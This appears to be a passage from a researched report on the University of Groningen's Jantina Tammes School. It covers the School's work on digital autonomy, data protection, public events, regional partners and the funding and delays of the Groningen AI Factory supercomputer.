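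Habits may be harder to change than software. Corien Prins, a law professor at Tilburg University who chairs the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, told Univers that colleagues call for a break with big tech but use its products themselves. She guessed that ninety percent of lecturers and researchers would say they use Copilot or ChatGPT. If a board forbade this, lecturers could object that they are free to choose their own teaching tools. Groningen's approach is to let staff try alternatives in small pilots and expand the ones that work. Nieboer also wants to avoid having too many different systems, so the university will eventually have to choose for staff who preferred something else.

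Alternatives may also create dependence. Campbell-Verduyn, a political economist in Groningen, warned that open software does not guarantee autonomy and that universities should be critical of it too. He and Gstrein founded the *Yearbook on Data Autonomy* with the university's press to avoid the big publishers. He told the University of Groningen that even this small initiative had not been easy.

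### Reusable data and privacy law

The working definition includes both spreading knowledge and protecting people's rights, and these can conflict. Open science encourages researchers to publish data that others can reuse for questions nobody has thought of yet. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

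Gstrein told Ploeger that technology companies undermine purpose limitation when they train AI models on researchers' work. That principle covers only personal data, though. An article on soil chemistry contains little personal information beyond the authors' names, so copyright and the contract with the publisher matter more. Interviews with patients, however, would fall under the GDPR even on a server that the university owned.

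The GDPR treats later scientific use of personal data as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. A university can therefore publish properly anonymised data openly and keep identifiable interviews in an archive where researchers have to apply for access. Running the archive on its own infrastructure would let the university set the conditions for access and see who opened a file. It would make little difference to the open data, since a company can download those and train a model on them wherever they are stored.

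## How does the School reach the public and regional policymakers?

The School develops lectures, workshops and courses for people outside the university. It also organises public events with Studium Generale, Science LinX and the University Museum, according to the University of Groningen. Studium Generale already organises public activities every week, and Science LinX, the science centre of the Faculty of Science and Engineering, introduces pupils, teachers and the general public to the faculty's research.

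The School also helps to organise Kenniscafés, monthly science cafés at the Forum, a cultural centre in the middle of the city. Scientists and other experts discuss a topical subject with anyone who is curious. In *Studium Generale Groningen*, a profile by the university's medical centre (UMCG), O'Connell of Studium Generale said that the aim is to present research as "a conversation, not a fixed result". Similarly, the School writes on its *Public Engagement* page that many people are curious about AI and robotics while others have doubts, and that it wants to help answer their questions and involve them in new research.

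### Lectures, a symposium and a festival

The School helped organise a Studium Generale lecture by Daniel Mügge, professor of political arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam. The announcement, Studium Generale Groningen's *Artificial Intelligence in Times of Geopolitical Conflict*, is undated, so the lecture may have taken place before 2025. The lecture started from the European Union's idea of "trustworthy" AI, in contrast to the dominance of technology companies in the United States and government surveillance in China. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing had shifted attention to military uses, and Mügge was to discuss how much room this left for AI that serves human wellbeing. Tickets cost at most four euros, students got in free, and the lecture was available by livestream.

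The School runs its own event, the Applied AI Symposium. George Azzopardi organised the eleventh edition, held on 28 January 2026, which was his last as theme coordinator. The programme in the Jantina Tammes School's *11th Applied AI Symposium* listed Jonida Milaj Weishaar of the university on innovation with data under the GDPR and the AI Act, Yannis Giotis and Yous van Halder on the insurer Univé's large-scale use of AI, and Rutger Roffel of the company New Nexus on using AI to solve customers' problems. The School asked readers to pass the invitation on to colleagues and students, so the symposium was mainly for people who already work with AI. The School hasn't published an attendance figure.

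Eureka!, a science festival at the Forum on 25 September 2026, reached far more people. According to the University of Groningen, over a thousand visitors came and 140 researchers took part. But the festival was university-wide. The School promoted it and passed on a call for volunteers, but it is unclear what the School contributed to the programme.

The same problem arises with many other events. The Jantina Tammes School's *2026* calendar has more than ninety entries, including PhD ceremonies, a travel grant and a summit in New Delhi. The School also uses its calendar to announce other organisations' events, so a listing doesn't prove that the School organised something. In 2025, for example, it listed a lecture by Marleen Stikker in Amsterdam on dependence on big tech, but the research institute Waag Futurelab ran the evening, as the Jantina Tammes School's *The State of the Internet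 2025* shows. No 2026 entry has "Kenniscafé" in its title, but the School may help with those evenings without listing them.

The School's events calendar shows which subjects it wants people to hear about. An evening in March 2026 at Usva, the student cultural centre, was about DigiD, the login for Dutch government services, and who controls the data behind it. A talk in February covered the "right to warn", the idea that people who work on advanced AI should be free to speak publicly about its risks. "The internet is broken. Is AI next?" took place in October at the Niemeyer building, a former tobacco factory that is now the city's IT hub.

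### Courses for organisations and schools

Most of the training on the calendar takes place in university rooms and teaches practical skills. An introduction to general AI tools appears ten times in 2026, and there are workshops on transcribing interviews, making maps and using AI in Excel. Most of these are probably for staff and students.

Two events in June were more clearly aimed at outsiders. On 5 June, the School held a Dutch-language masterclass for organisations wondering whether AI was the solution for them. On 18 June, a network on AI in secondary education in the northern Netherlands held its first meeting at the House of Connections. Such a network reaches young people through their schools. It is still too new to judge, but it could be more effective than a course for a few dozen pupils, since a teacher who learns how to handle chatbots in homework will use that knowledge with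 every class.

Researchers also need help making contact with societal partners. A workshop on 17 June, "From Awkward Emails to Real Collaboration", was for PhD students and others who wanted to involve such partners in their research. The School also held short online drop-in sessions in the spring, including one in May.

### What the regional partners do

The Jantina Tammes School shows the logos of 21 partners on its home page, without explaining what each has contributed. The partners range from the computer company Dell to O2G2, which runs public secondary schools in the city. The table covers the main public and regional partners.

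| Partner | Main task | Connection with the School's work |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces of Groningen, Drenthe and Friesland | regional government | energy roadmap planned for the province of Groningen |
| Municipality of Groningen | city government | no joint result stated |
| DUO | student finance and other education services | no joint result stated |
| RDW | vehicle approval and registration | Vellinga has studied its approval of self-driving cars |
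| AI Hub Northern Netherlands | regional network for applying AI | School represents the university |
| European Digital Innovation Hub | digital support for companies and public bodies | no joint result stated |
| University of the North | cooperation between educational institutions | university cited it in support of the AI Factory |

Some of these partners may have supplied data, speakers or internships without anyone writing about it. RDW and DUO are natural partners for a School that studies autonomous vehicles and access to online public services. But Vellinga's analysis of the RDW's liability predates the School, so it can't be a result of the partnership.

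The most concrete plan is a roadmap for the digital and energy transition in the province of Groningen, which Michele Cucuzzella wants to base on information gathered with the university's other Schools in the coming years. The University of Groningen has given no completion date and doesn't mention a commission from the provincial government. Without a commission, the province would be free to ignore the roadmap. An event on the energy system of the future, held at the Drents Museum in Assen on 26 November 2026, was at least an opportunity to discuss the subject outside the university.

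### How Groningen got the AI Factory

The best-documented link between the School and regional policy is the AI Factory, mostly through one person, Ronald Stolk. He started the Data Autonomy project because he was worried about the university's dependence on big technology companies, and he also took up the problem nationally within SURF, as he explained to Corporaal (2025) in *AI Factory in Groningen advances digital sovereignty*.

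In 2024 the European Union asked countries to apply to host AI Factories, so that Europe would depend less on the United States and China for computing power. Stolk assembled a team for a Dutch application. He told Corporaal that he was "more or less at the heart" of it. The EU requires the host country to pay part of the cost, so the team needed money and broad support as well as a technical plan. The university and its medical centre responded enthusiastically to the idea of locating the facility in Groningen.

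The regional funding for the AI Factory came first. On 10 February 2025, the leaders of the economic agenda for Groningen and the board of the regional recovery programme allowed the procedure for a contribution to begin, according to *Q&A AI Factory*, an internal briefing included in the Noordenveld municipal council's papers. On 9 April, Jakob Klompien presented the economic agenda of Nij Begun at the university. The next day, the University of Groningen's *Broad UG support for AI Factory* (2025) noted that the decision on the Factory was still to come. By late June, Nij Begun had allocated €60 million and the Dutch government had pledged another €70 million, according to the University of Groningen's *AI Factory in Groningen* (2025).

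The University of Groningen's *It is official* (2025) announced European approval in October. The government's letter to parliament that December, the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), gives the exact amounts. EuroHPC, the European partnership for supercomputers, contributes €71.7 million, six ministries together contribute €70.9 million and Nij Begun contributes €60 million, for a total of €202.6 million. Most of the ministries' €70.9 million comes from Economic Affairs (€31 million) and Defence (€30 million). The education ministry pays less than €4 million, so although researchers will use the Factory, the government is funding it mainly for economic and security reasons.

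The region pays almost 30 percent, which is a lot for an area still repairing earthquake damage. According to TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, half of the computing time will go to projects that EuroHPC selects and half to Dutch projects, both through open calls. TNO mentions no share for the north. A company in Groningen would therefore have to compete with one in Eindhoven, and the region's return depends on jobs, the people the Factory attracts and the help local organisations get with their applications.

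### Who builds and runs it

The Dutch AI Factory Foundation leads the consortium and has four partners. SURF looks after the supercomputer. TNO contributes its experience with data and with building a Dutch language model, GPT-NL. The AI Coalition for the Netherlands connects companies, researchers and public bodies that work on AI. Samenwerking Noord, a network of northern organisations, provides the regional connections. Neither the university nor the School is a member.

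The university and the medical centre have promised knowledge instead. The university saw opportunities in logistics. Wiro Niessen, dean of the medical centre, mentioned Lifelines, a study that has followed 167,000 people in the north for nearly twenty years. Researchers could analyse these data with AI to find out why some people develop a disease and how to prevent it.

The Factory would not solve the problem that first worried Stolk. Users can develop and train models there, but TNO says the Factory will not run AI services. A lecturer could use it to adapt an open model to a course, for example, but would need another computer to run the model for students every day. The university's email and documents would also stay where they are. The Factory reduces dependence on foreign companies only for the computing power needed to develop AI, and leaves the everyday dependence to the university's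 own programme.

### The first northern user

The expertise centre opened well before the supercomputer. The government had planned to start the centre in April 2026 and wanted it to help Dutch organisations use AI Factories in other countries until the supercomputer was ready.

The first northern organisation to benefit from the Groningen AI factory was KOWW, a centre in the Drenthe village of Schipborg that studies invasive water plants. Exotic species such as cabomba can clog waterways, and monitoring them takes a lot of time and money. KOWW is developing a platform that uses drone images to recognise the plants under water. It ran its first experiments on the University of Groningen's supercomputer but needed more power, according to GIC's *Eerste Noordelijke organisatie profiteert al van Groningse AI-fabriek*.

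KOWW's first application for European computing time failed because it contained too little technical information. KOWW then got help from the expertise centre, including Edwin Kuipers of the AI Coalition, and applied again. This time approval took two days, and KOWW's technical partners now train the platform on a supercomputer in Bulgaria. Municipalities, provinces and water boards in the north are helping to develop the platform.

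This small case is useful because advice made the difference between rejection and approval, and the region already had that advice without its own supercomputer. GIC doesn't mention the School, so the case is evidence for the expertise centre and not for the School. KOWW's Leon Sterk thought the platform could not have been developed without the AI Factory. That seems true of the European network the Factory gives access to, but the Groningen supercomputer does not exist yet.

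### A later and smaller supercomputer

The opening date has moved several times. In June and October 2025, the university expected the Factory to be operational in 2027. Corporaal reported in November that the supercomputer would be working by January 2027. Six weeks later, the government expected it in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on the European tender. The current date is early 2028, about a year later than Stolk and his colleagues had hoped.

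In September 2026 SURF chose the site of the data centre company Eurofiber on the Zernike Campus for the supercomputer, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* (2026). The original plan had put the computer in the Niemeyer building, where the expertise centre is. Construction should take place in 2027. SURF preferred the Zernike site partly because a local heating company reuses nearly all the waste heat and the cooling needs no drinking water or surface water. The data centre is already connected to the electricity grid, so the computer should not add to the pressure on the grid, though it will use power. Cucuzzella's roadmap would have to deal with this kind of trade-off between AI and energy.

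The computer will also be less powerful than planned. In a presentation to Groningen's city council in May 2025, Kuipers spoke of more than 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training. By August 2026, the €64 million budget was no longer enough because the prices of processors, memory and storage had risen so much, SURF's Axel Berg told the regional broadcaster RTV Noord, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek wordt kleiner dan verwacht* (2026). OOG's report gives no new estimate from Berg of the computer's size.

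How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the computer. JTS Scholar Bart Verheij had told Corporaal that the European factories were never meant to match the capacity available elsewhere, and that what people build and how they build it also matter. A smaller machine may be enough for a model that recognises water plants. The most advanced general models need far more capacity, and the government expects them to come from much larger "gigafactories", funded mostly with private money. But a smaller computer means fewer projects or longer waiting times, whatever the projects are for.

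The consortium has to carry out a midterm review in 2029, when the computer should have been running for at least a year. Martijn Gribnau, who led the Dutch bank de Volksbank from 2020 to 2024 and then joined the American AI company Quant, will become the Factory's new general director on 11 January 2027, according to Groningen.nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Volksbank wordt directeur Groningse AI-fabriek* (2026).

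### The School's part

Stolk now coordinates the School's theme of digital sovereignty and leads the digitisation programme of Nij Begun's economic agenda, which supplied the €60 million. These roles connect the School directly to regional policy, but they don't make the application the School's work. Gstrein was the coordinator for data autonomy in 2024, and Corporaal attributes the efforts to Stolk and SURF. The School contributed by hosting the Data Autonomy project, which Stolk had already started out of the same concern about big tech.

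The School also has links with the consortium. It lists TNO, Samenwerking Noord and the AI Coalition among its partners, and represents the university in the Coalition. It could use these contacts to tell researchers about calls for computing time, or to bring lawyers and ethicists into projects early. TNO wants the Factory to develop guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI, work that would suit the School's researchers.

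So far this is mostly an intention. When the board reappointed Ming Cao in September 2026, the University of Groningen said the School's next phase would focus particularly on the opportunities created by the AI Factory and on stronger regional, national and international connections. None of the School's news headlines from then until mid-October was about the Factory. The October event on the future of the internet and AI took place in the same building as the expertise centre, but the calendar gives no sign that the School and the centre organised it together.

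No provincial or municipal policy document that cites the School's advice appears to be public. The School is linked to regional policy through Stolk's work for the economic agenda, the School's place in the AI Hub and the AI Coalition, and events where officials and researchers can meet. These contacts can influence a decision without being mentioned in the final text, so it is impossible to tell how often they do.
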